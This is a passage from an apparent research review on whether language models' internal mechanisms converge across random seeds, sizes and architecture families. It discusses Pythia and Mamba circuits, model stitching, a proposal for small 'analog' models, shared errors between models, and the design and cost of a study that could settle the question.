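The heads that fill these roles change during training. In Pythia-160M, head 6 in layer 4 became a name-mover head after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion, a tenth of the way through training. The head that contributed most to continuing sequences such as "Monday, Tuesday" lost this function near the end of training, just as a head in the last layer gained it. The model's performance on the tasks hardly changed. Yao and colleagues' ten seeds of Pythia-410M showed similar turnover in the heads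 that match verbs to their subjects.

To check whether the algorithm had changed as well, Tigges and colleagues used path patching on each stage. They divided the effect of the heads with the expected role by the effect of all heads that could have influenced the next stage. The result was generally above 50 per cent, and above 70 per cent for the heads that choose the name. It stayed stable over training at every size from 160M to 2.8B. (The 70M model never learned the task.)

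This is better evidence of a shared mechanism than a similarity score, because it comes from intervening on the connections. But a ratio of 60 per cent means that heads outside the known roles produce the other 40 per cent of the effect, and those heads could do quite different things in two models. The circuit in Pythia-160M also lacks the duplicate-token heads found in the larger models' circuits. Copy-suppression heads help Pythia find the right name, whereas in the original study of GPT-2 small they worked against it.

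Larger models use more components for the same task. The correlation between model size and the number of components in a circuit ranged from 0.6 to 0.9, depending on the task. Tigges and colleagues take this as a sign that larger models spread each role over more heads. If so, a study that pairs heads one to one could miss a mechanism that two models share.

Tigges and colleagues also found that circuits in larger models change less from one checkpoint to the next. This finding does not show convergence between models, because each model is compared only with its own earlier checkpoints. The study covers a single architecture family and does not compare seeds. Tigges and colleagues expect that harder tasks, which allow more solutions, may show different trends.

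### Induction in Mamba

Because Mamba has no attention heads, it can't contain the induction circuit in its usual form. Wang and colleagues, who had matched its features with Pythia's, used path patching to find out how Mamba-130M completes a repeated sequence. In "plum river gate plum", their method corresponds to the following steps:

1. They changed "river" to another word and recorded the running state of each layer just before the second "plum".
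2. They inserted these altered states into the original run, one layer at a time. The score for "river" fell most with layer 17 and somewhat with layer 20. The other layers hardly mattered.
3. They traced where layer 17 had received the information. It entered the state at "gate", one position after "river".
4. They changed the inputs to the convolution at "gate", which combines the current token with the three before it. Altering either "plum" or "river" there had a large effect.

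The convolution thus performs much of the function of a previous-token head by bringing "plum" and "river" together. Layer 17 stores the pair in its state, and the model retrieves "river" from that state at the second "plum". Wang and colleagues conclude that both families use the same algorithm, which stores each token with its predecessor and later looks it up.

The difference is a delay of one position, which Wang and colleagues call the off-by-one motif. A Transformer's induction head collects "river" directly from the position of "river". Mamba could also write the pair into its state at that position, since the convolution has already received both words, but it does so one position later, at "gate". Wang and colleagues saw the same delay in an early look at the John-and-Mary task, and they don't know what causes it. Because of the delay, a researcher who looked for the circuit in Mamba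 by intervening on layer 17's input at "river", where a Transformer's induction head would attend, would probably find little effect.

Much of this resemblance follows from the task itself, which limits what it tells us about convergence. Any model that completes repeated sequences of arbitrary tokens has to keep track of which token followed which and use the current token to look up what came next. The models differ in their choice of components, where they had more freedom. Wang and colleagues describe their comparison as qualitative, and they made it in one Mamba model of 130 million parameters. For comparison A, their result shows that two small models of different families can share a simple algorithm, but not that larger ones share more.

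### How seeds choose among solutions

When a task has several good solutions, models trained from different seeds can learn different ones. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) studied this in *A Toy Model of Universality*, using small networks trained to combine shuffles. Five objects can be shuffled in 120 ways. The network receives two shuffles and has to name the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing both in turn.

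The networks solve this with what mathematicians call representations (a different sense of the word from the one used for activations). A representation ρ assigns a matrix to each shuffle so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined shuffle. To combine *a* and *b*, the network gives each candidate answer *c* the score

trace(ρ(*a*) · ρ(*b*) · ρ(*c*⁻¹))

where *c*⁻¹ is the shuffle that undoes *c*, and the trace is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. The score is highest when *c* is the right answer.

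The simplest useful representation, called the sign, is a single number, +1 for shuffles that take an even number of swaps and −1 for those that take an odd number. Two odd shuffles combine to an even one, so knowing their signs narrows the answer to 60 of the 120 candidates. Any of several larger representations identifies the answer exactly.

Chughtai and colleagues confirmed this account by ablation. Their main network used the sign representation and the standard representation, which consists of 4 × 4 matrices. Removing the standard representation from the network's neurons raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than the 4.79 of random guessing. Removing the sign representation raised it only to 0.0009.

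Chughtai and colleagues then trained 50 networks that differed only in their seeds. Most used the sign and the standard representation, but some used another 4 × 4 representation or one of two 5 × 5 ones, and some used more than two representations. The networks also learned the representations in different orders. In further tests with seven kinds of group, both Transformers and simpler networks without attention followed the general method. They see these results as evidence for weak universality and against strong universality.

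Neither accuracy nor the general method reveals which solution a network has learned. A researcher who analysed only one of the 50 networks might report its two representations as the way networks solve the task. It is less clear whether larger networks would vary in the same way across seeds. Suppose five representations are useful, and a small network has room for only two, selected at random. Two small networks trained from different seeds would then have the same pair only one time in ten, whereas networks with room for all five would always match. Greater capacity could therefore make networks more alike even if no single solution were best.

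The study's Transformers had more parameters than its simpler networks but consistently learned fewer representations, which counts against this idea. The networks also differed in architecture, so this is an imperfect test of size, but it shows that models with more capacity don't necessarily learn more of the available solutions. Language models may also vary less than these networks, because a language model improves its predictions with each new regularity it learns, while a network that has learned one complete solution to the shuffling task gains little from a second.

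### Four seeds of a very small language model

In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) compared four seeds on real text. Their models have 3 million parameters, two attention layers with eight heads each, and no MLPs. The seeds changed the initial weights and the order of the training batches.

Susceptibility measures how a head affects the prediction of a given token in its context, based on small random changes to the head's weights. A negative value suggests that the head supports the token, and a positive value suggests that the head works against it. Each token in context gets a list of 16 numbers, one per head, and the program UMAP turns these lists into a map that places similar ones close together. Because the map depends only on the distances between lists, different seeds can be compared without first matching their heads.

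In all four seeds, the same kinds of token occupied the same parts of the map. Word beginnings, word endings, numbers and repeated sequences each had their own region, and spaces and line breaks formed a separate outgrowth. The maps also developed similarly during training, with repeated sequences moving apart from other tokens as the induction circuit formed. The seeds differed in some details.

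The overall shape of the maps is weaker evidence than it looks. In the main seed, a single direction, running from tokens that most heads support to tokens that most heads oppose, accounts for 95 per cent of the variance at the end of training. That direction alone would produce a long, thin map, whatever the individual heads had learned. The arrangement of token types within the map is more informative, but UMAP does not preserve large distances reliably, and the resemblance between seeds is largely a visual judgment. A similarity score computed from the original lists would measure how close the four seeds are. All four models are the same size, so they can't show whether the resemblance grows with scale. They do show that even very small language models trained from different seeds can share a large-scale organization, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that such models are simply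 unlike one another.

### Moving activations between models

If two models share a mechanism, one might be able to use the other's activations after a suitable translation. One way to test this is model stitching, which connects the early layers of one model to the later layers of another through a small trained layer. Success is stronger evidence than a similarity score, because the receiving model has to use the translated activations in its own computation. But the connecting layer can also perform part of the computation, and the more flexible it is, the weaker the evidence about the original models.

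In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) trained a small network to translate one model's middle-layer activations into another's, using Qwen2-0.5B, Phi-3-mini, Mistral-7B and FLAN-T5-base. He then checked, for 20 new questions, whether the translated vector was closest to the receiving model's own vector for the same question. In the three pairs without FLAN-T5, 45 to 50 per cent of questions matched this way, compared with 5 per cent by chance. From Qwen2 to FLAN-T5, only 5 per cent matched, although the two models' middle layers had a neighbour overlap of 0.18 to 0.30, several times that of untrained versions.

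The main test was whether a translated vector could influence the receiving model's output. Cárdenas Piepereit gave the model the prompt "Answer:", replaced the activation at its last token with the translated vector for a question, and had the model generate 25 tokens. A trial succeeded if the receiving model's representation of this text was closer to that question than to the other 19. As a control, he inserted the vector of an unrelated question.

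| Transfer | Success with the right vector | Success with the control |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-0.5B to Phi-3-mini | 7 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Qwen2-0.5B to Mistral-7B | 0 of 30 | 1 of 30 |
| Phi-3-mini to Mistral-7B | 0 of 30 | 1 of 30 |

The one positive result is fragile. After correction for testing three pairs, its *p*-value is 0.047, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. With six successes instead of seven, it would have been 0.09. The 30 trials are also not independent, because they are three attempts at each of ten questions. The seven successes could come from as few as three questions, and three questions that all favour the right vector would give a *p*-value of 0.25 before correction. The successful texts were usually related to the question but did not answer it. For example, after receiving the vector for "What is the square of 9?", Phi-3-mini wrote about the area of a triangle.

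The failures are also hard to interpret. Mistral-7B was the receiving model in both, so the method may not work on Mistral, perhaps because of the layer chosen or because the model ran at reduced numerical precision. Inserting one of Mistral's own vectors, without any translation, would have tested this, but the study reports no such control. The study's single author also relied on AI agents to write the code, run the experiments and analyse the results, and the paper has had no independent human review.

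Despite its title, the study doesn't show whether transfer depends on architecture family. All four models are Transformers, and the three pairs in the main test are all decoder-only models, which read text from left to right. They differ in size, training data and developer, any of which could explain why one transfer worked and two did not. The study also doesn't test models that differ only in random seed, so we don't know how often the method would succeed between them. The more useful finding is that the two transfers to Mistral failed even though translation into its activations had worked about as well as for Phi-3-mini. So a translation can identify the right question in another model's activations without that model being able to use the result.

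## What the convergence claim is used for and what would test it

People usually cite convergence to justify applying what they learned from one model to another, or trusting what several models agree on. Each of these uses requires its own premise, which comparisons A, B and C often test only indirectly.

### From small models to large ones

Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025) base a policy proposal on convergence in the position paper *Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models*. They want regulators to require any laboratory that releases a frontier model to publish a small analog of it within one to three months. The analog would have a similar architecture and 0.5 to 5 per cent of the frontier model's parameters. The laboratory would train it on the same data and then distil it from the frontier model, which means training it to imitate that model's outputs. Outside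 researchers could develop safety methods on the analog, and the laboratory would transfer those methods to the frontier model.

The plan requires a small model to resemble a much larger one. Upadhyay and colleagues argue that it does because representations become more similar as models scale. But that trend describes similarity among large models, and none of comparisons A, B and C measures how similar a small model is to a large one. Convergence among large models could count against the plan, because if models approach a common structure as they grow, small models are the furthest from it. Suppose all large models lie within 1 unit of each other and the small ones lie 10 units away. A finding would then transfer easily between large models, but studying a small model would be a poor way to discover it.

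The paper also cites experiments in which researchers moved steering vectors (directions added to a model's activations to change its behaviour) from smaller models to larger ones. In those experiments the receiving model was at most eight times the size of the source, while a frontier model would be 20 to 200 times the size of its analog. The researchers also had to fit a map between the two models, which a laboratory with access to both could do but an outsider with only the analog could not.

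Distillation supports the proposal better than convergence does. An analog that imitates a particular large model may resemble it even if models in general don't converge. Similar outputs don't guarantee similar internals, so the laboratory would have to test findings about the analog on the large model. The proposal's list of what a laboratory must release doesn't include such a test.

Findings about what a model represents may transfer to other models better than findings about particular weights. *Wiring Beats Blending* (2026) examines whether Pythia-1.4B can be converted into a 410M model. The two models' representations align strongly (a linear fit reaches an *R*² of 0.84), but their weights align only weakly, and projecting the large model's weights down to the smaller size destroys their function.

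Other effects may be too weak to detect in a small model. *Training-Driven Representational Geometry Modularization Predicts Brain Alignment in Language Models* (2026) reports that models whose representations have lower curvature predict brain activity better at a given stage of training. The effect is consistent only in larger models such as Pythia-1B, so a study of only smaller models could have missed it.

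### A reported break between small and large models

*Scale Determines Whether Language Models Organize Representation Geometry for Prediction* (Xu, 2026) reported a qualitative difference between models of different sizes. The unembedding, which turns a model's final representation into a score for each token, depends mainly on certain directions in that representation. Xu tested whether the distances between a layer's representations match those directions better than they match random subspaces of the same dimension.

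In seven Pythia models and three from other families, intermediate layers passed the test clearly, peaking at 9 to 24 standard deviations above the random subspaces. The late layers kept this organization in models with at least 2,048 coordinates per vector, but gradually lost it during training in models with at most 1,024, even though those models' predictions kept improving. Pythia models up to 410M are in the smaller group and those from 1B up are in the larger one, so every size trained with ten seeds is in the smaller group.

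If the result holds, distances in the late layers of a small model are a poor guide to those in a large one. The difference may be more superficial than it looks, because the organization reappeared when Xu removed a few dominant directions. The test also compares each model only with its own unembedding, so two large models could both pass it with quite different geometries. Passing is therefore not evidence of convergence between them.

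Xu has since rewritten and retitled the paper. The November 2026 version, *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, no longer makes the claim about scale in its main text. It is safer to treat the break as provisional until someone reproduces it.

### From one large model to others

A researcher who finds a mechanism in a large Llama model and expects it in a Qwen model of similar size assumes the family gap is small for that mechanism. Comparison A tests only whether the gap shrinks with size, and a gap that halves can still be too wide to justify that expectation.

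Whether a finding carries over from one model to another depends largely on how detailed it is. Lombardo and Trimigno (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, studied eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. In all of them, information about the next token passes through the same three phases across the layers. In the first phase, the layers assemble a set of candidate tokens, but the share of this work done by attention layers and by MLPs differs between the families. A description of the phases would therefore carry over from Qwen to OLMo, but a claim about which component assembles the candidates might not. Both families are Transformers, so the differences could be larger for a model with another architecture, such as Mamba.

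Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, also find more agreement on broad structure than on detail. They compared 16 models, including GPT-2, Llama, Qwen and Mistral models. For each pair of models, they ranked all pairs of sentences by distance in each model and correlated the two rankings. On web text the correlation was about 0.53. When they kept only sentence pairs that were close neighbours in at least one model, the correlation fell to about 0.10 for the smallest neighbourhoods, which held 0.5 per cent of the sentences, and to about 0.31 for neighbourhoods of 20 per cent.

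Some of that fall in correlation probably comes from the method. Neighbouring sentences cover a narrow range of distances, so the same amount of noise lowers the correlation more. Comparing two seeds of one model in the same way would show how large a fall to expect within a single family.

One way to test a general claim is to specify it using one model family and then apply it unchanged to others. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) fits a relation on Pythia between a model's prediction error and how closely its completions match people's in meaning, then applies it unchanged to five OLMo checkpoints and five other models. The resulting 160 data points are 16 repeated measurements of each checkpoint or model, so they amount to far fewer independent tests. The same procedure would work for a claim about a circuit.

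### How many seeds a finding needs

If seeds agree more as models grow, a researcher could study a single large model but would need several small ones. This is the conclusion that comparison B supports most directly. Pythia's predictions fit this pattern of growing agreement up to 410M parameters. Trott's attention curves are less clear. Pairs of larger models correlated more strongly in his regression, but the 14M seeds formed the tightest group.

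Even a clear yes to B would not be enough for most researchers, because B is about average distances and a researcher usually cares about one mechanism. Seeds can be close on average while a minority lacks that mechanism, as in the experiments where Zhao and colleagues' models split into groups. If 10 per cent of seeds lack it, a researcher who examines a single seed will find the mechanism nine times out of ten and see no sign of the exceptions. There is a 35 per cent chance that ten seeds will all have it, and a researcher needs 29 seeds for a 95 per cent chance of including at least one that doesn't.

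Researchers often work with only one seed per model size. *Start Making Sense(s)* bases its main analyses on the standard release of each Pythia model and covers the other seeds in an appendix. It uses the 14M model as a "model organism" for developing the method, and the 410M model because it performs nearly as well as the 12B model and is easier to study. Similar performance is a reasonable basis for choosing a model, but it is weak evidence that the two models solve the task in the same way.

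Models that differ only in seed also share their training settings. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) finds that settings such as batch size change how many dimensions the unembedding effectively uses, so a result that holds in all ten seeds might still depend on their shared batch size.

### From agreement to a shared model of reality

Under the strong reading of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, agreement between models is a sign that they are recovering the structure of the world. Landau and Keren object in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that a similarity score can't establish what a model's internal states are about.

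The disjunction problem, which the philosopher Jerry Fodor raised about minds, also applies to convergence between models. Suppose an internal state becomes active whenever a dog appears, and also when a horse appears in poor light. The state might mean "dog", in which case the horse is a mistake, or it might mean "dog or badly lit horse", in which case there is no mistake. The state occurs on exactly the same occasions either way. If a second model has a state that responds to the same dogs and horses, the two models align perfectly, but this doesn't help determine which meaning is correct.

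A positive result on comparison A would therefore not be enough here, however high the scores. Models trained on similar text could also share a misconception, so they could agree and still be wrong. The models Usama and Chang studied were more alike on the problems that most of them got wrong.

Landau and Keren favour the philosopher Nicholas Shea's view that a state gets its content from the role it plays in a system's success, including how later parts of the system use it. Learning can give a state such a role, so on this view a language model can have representations without an evolutionary history. The state is better read as "dog" if later layers use it to predict words like "barks" and the model does worse when text about a horse activates it. Testing this requires the same interventions that researchers use to study circuits.

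One of their supporting arguments is weaker. They present Gröger and colleagues' work on chance similarity as a practical form of Fodor's disjunction problem. But that work is about two models resembling each other by chance, and the disjunction problem would remain even if the resemblance were perfect and not due to chance.

### Models that fail together

The worry that similar models will make the same mistakes depends least on convergence, because researchers can measure shared errors without looking inside the models. The relevant evidence comes from applying comparison A to outputs, and it is fairly good.

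Kim and colleagues examined the consequences in a simulated job market. They had 20 language models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. When each of 20 firms used a randomly chosen model, about 20 per cent of applicants got no interview, compared with the 0.3 per cent expected if the firms had chosen applicants at random. Shared error does not explain all of this difference, because all the firms were filling the same job and some applicants may not have suited it.

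Shared errors also distort evaluation. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the grading model overrated those less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake.

Shared errors alone don't show that models share mechanisms. Kim and colleagues suggest that similar representations may explain the errors. Researchers could test this by checking whether pairs of models with more similar representations share more errors than other pairs of equal accuracy. The answer matters for repairs because two models may give the same wrong answer for different reasons, and a fix that works inside one may then do nothing in the other.

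### Absolute and relative convergence

A study could answer yes to all three comparisons and still leave the role of architecture unclear. The following distances are invented.

| | Small models | Large models |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between seeds of one family | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Distance between families | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| Difference | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Ratio | 1.17 | 1.20 |

Large models are closer together than small ones in absolute terms. The distance between families is smaller (A), as is the distance between seeds (B), and small models that differ only in seed are further apart than large models from different families (C). But relative to the variation between seeds, architecture matters about as much in large models as in small ones. Changing the family adds 17 per cent to the seed distance in small models and 20 per cent in large ones.

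Different uses of the claim require different kinds of convergence. Suppose a tool built for one model works on another whenever the distance between them is below 0.15. It would transfer between large models from different families but fail even between two small models that differ only in seed, so a user of the tool needs only absolute convergence. The claim that architecture matters less as models grow requires the ratio to fall towards 1.

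A flat ratio could also be an artifact of the measure. If chance similarity in wider models had divided every distance by three, the large models' distances would be 0.10 and 0.117, almost exactly the figures in the table. Absolute convergence is therefore informative only after correcting for chance similarity.

One kind of convergence can occur without the other in real data. In Wang and colleagues' comparison of Pythia and Mamba features, the family shortfall and the seed shortfall both shrank with size, but the ratio between them rose. But ratios are hard to measure precisely when the distances are small. If each distance for the large models in the table were uncertain by 0.01, the ratio could be between 1.0 and 1.4.

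### A study that would decide the matter

A decisive study would need to measure the seed spread and the family gap at every size. Three families (Transformer, Mamba and RWKV), four sizes (160M, 800M, 2.8B and 8B) and five seeds in each cell would make 60 models. Each size would provide 30 pairs within a family and 75 between families, but all 105 pairs would come from the same 15 models. The analysis should therefore resample models rather than pairs, to avoid standard errors that are too small, as they are in Trott's regression.

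All the models should share a corpus, a tokenizer and, as far as the designs allow, their training settings. Two families with equal parameter counts may not predict equally well, so the researchers should save checkpoints and also compare the families at equal loss. A few extra models trained on a separate corpus would help show how much of any convergence comes from the data. Models already on the market are a poor substitute because their training histories are often unclear. Kim and colleagues knew of no published link between Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, yet they found that when both models got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 99.87 per cent of the time.

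The choice of text and layers can change the result of a convergence test. *A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) measures how closely the distances between the hidden states of a prompt's tokens resemble distances on a tree. Model size alone predicts this resemblance weakly, and its effect reverses between subject areas and depends on the layer. Researchers testing convergence should therefore choose the layers in advance and report results for each kind of text separately.

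Tests of convergence should also include sentences that differ in controlled ways. Wu and Khosla found a correlation between models of 0.48 across varied sentences but only 0.33 among sentences with the same syntactic form and different content. They also altered the sentences given to one model and measured how much its agreement with the other model fell. Changes of logical scope, such as turning "not all the guests left" into "none of the guests left", reduced agreement more than changes to syntax, event roles or discourse did. A study that used only varied web text would miss these differences.

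Geometric comparisons of models also need a causal check, because they can miss small differences that change predictions. After "She poured the milk into the", for example, a model may give "cup" and "glass" nearly equal scores. A slight shift in the difference between those scores can determine which word it predicts, but barely affects a distance computed over the whole vocabulary. Xu's rewritten paper reports an experiment that altered the final representation in ten models along the 5 per cent of directions that the unembedding amplifies least. The scores moved less than under random changes of the same length, but the predictions changed several times as much on average. Xu infers that two models could look nearly identical by centered kernel alignment (CKA) and still choose different words, but did not test this on CKA itself.

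The causal part of the test could start with a few known behaviours, such as completing a repeated sequence or matching a verb to its subject. Researchers would locate the mechanism behind each behaviour in one model, predict which intervention should break the same behaviour in another, and then try that intervention. The success rate of these predictions between two seeds of one model family would be the baseline for judging the success rate between families.

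Every measure also needs its own baselines: shuffled inputs, untrained models of each size and, for methods such as sparse autoencoders, a repeat run on the same model. The study should measure distances between models of different sizes, which would directly test the premise of the analog proposal.

The researchers should say beforehand what each outcome would mean. If corrected distances shrink and the ratio falls towards 1, architecture is having less effect. If the distances shrink and the ratio stays flat, models are becoming more alike for reasons that affect seeds and families equally. If the seeds keep converging while the family gap levels off, each family is approaching its own endpoint.

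### Existing models and the cost of the missing ones

Models already exist for some of the cells. They include the Pythia and Mamba releases, the Open-GPT2 models, and the Parc suite, which Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) trained for *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*.

| Models | Families | Parameters | Runs per size and family | Corpus |
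|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, smaller sizes | Transformer | 14–410 million | 10 | The Pile |
| Pythia, larger sizes | Transformer | 1–12 billion | 1 main run | The Pile |
| Mamba | State-space | 130 million–2.8 billion | 1 | The Pile |
| Open-GPT2 | Transformer | 117 and 345 million | 5 | OpenWebText |
| Parc | Transformer, Mamba, RWKV | 130–169 million | 6 | OpenWebText |

Parc comes closest to the design. It has six seeds for each of three model families, and models with the same seed were trained on the same text at the same steps. But it covers only one size, and training stopped after 4,000 steps, or about 2.1 billion tokens. Pythia's previous-token heads are only beginning to form at that point. Michaelov and colleagues report that from step 80 onwards the models' log-probabilities for words correlate at 0.93 or more, across families as well as seeds. Much of this agreement probably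 reflects simple statistics, since word frequency, short word sequences and similarity to the context explain up to 98 per cent of the variance in the models' predictions.

Few large models have been trained with several random seeds. Upadhyay and colleagues estimate that training an 8B model from scratch takes 5,700 GPU-hours and costs $70,053 at Amazon's on-demand prices. If each GPU sustains 400 trillion operations per second and training takes six operations per parameter per token, that is enough to train on about 170 billion tokens. Training on 300 billion tokens, the number used for Pythia, would cost about $123,000.

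At that rate, the cheapest useful addition is at 2.8B, where Pythia and Mamba models trained on the same corpus already exist. Training four more seeds of each would cost about $344,000, or $43,000 per run. The full set of 60 models would cost about $2.7 million, including $1.8 million for the 8B models. These figures exclude failed runs, storage and analysis.

Upadhyay and colleagues put the full cost of an analog, about $93,000, at roughly 0.1 per cent of a frontier model's training budget, based on a figure from 2023. At that ratio, training four extra seeds of one frontier model would cost about $370 million, so a trend measured in models of up to 8B parameters would have to be extrapolated to frontier models.
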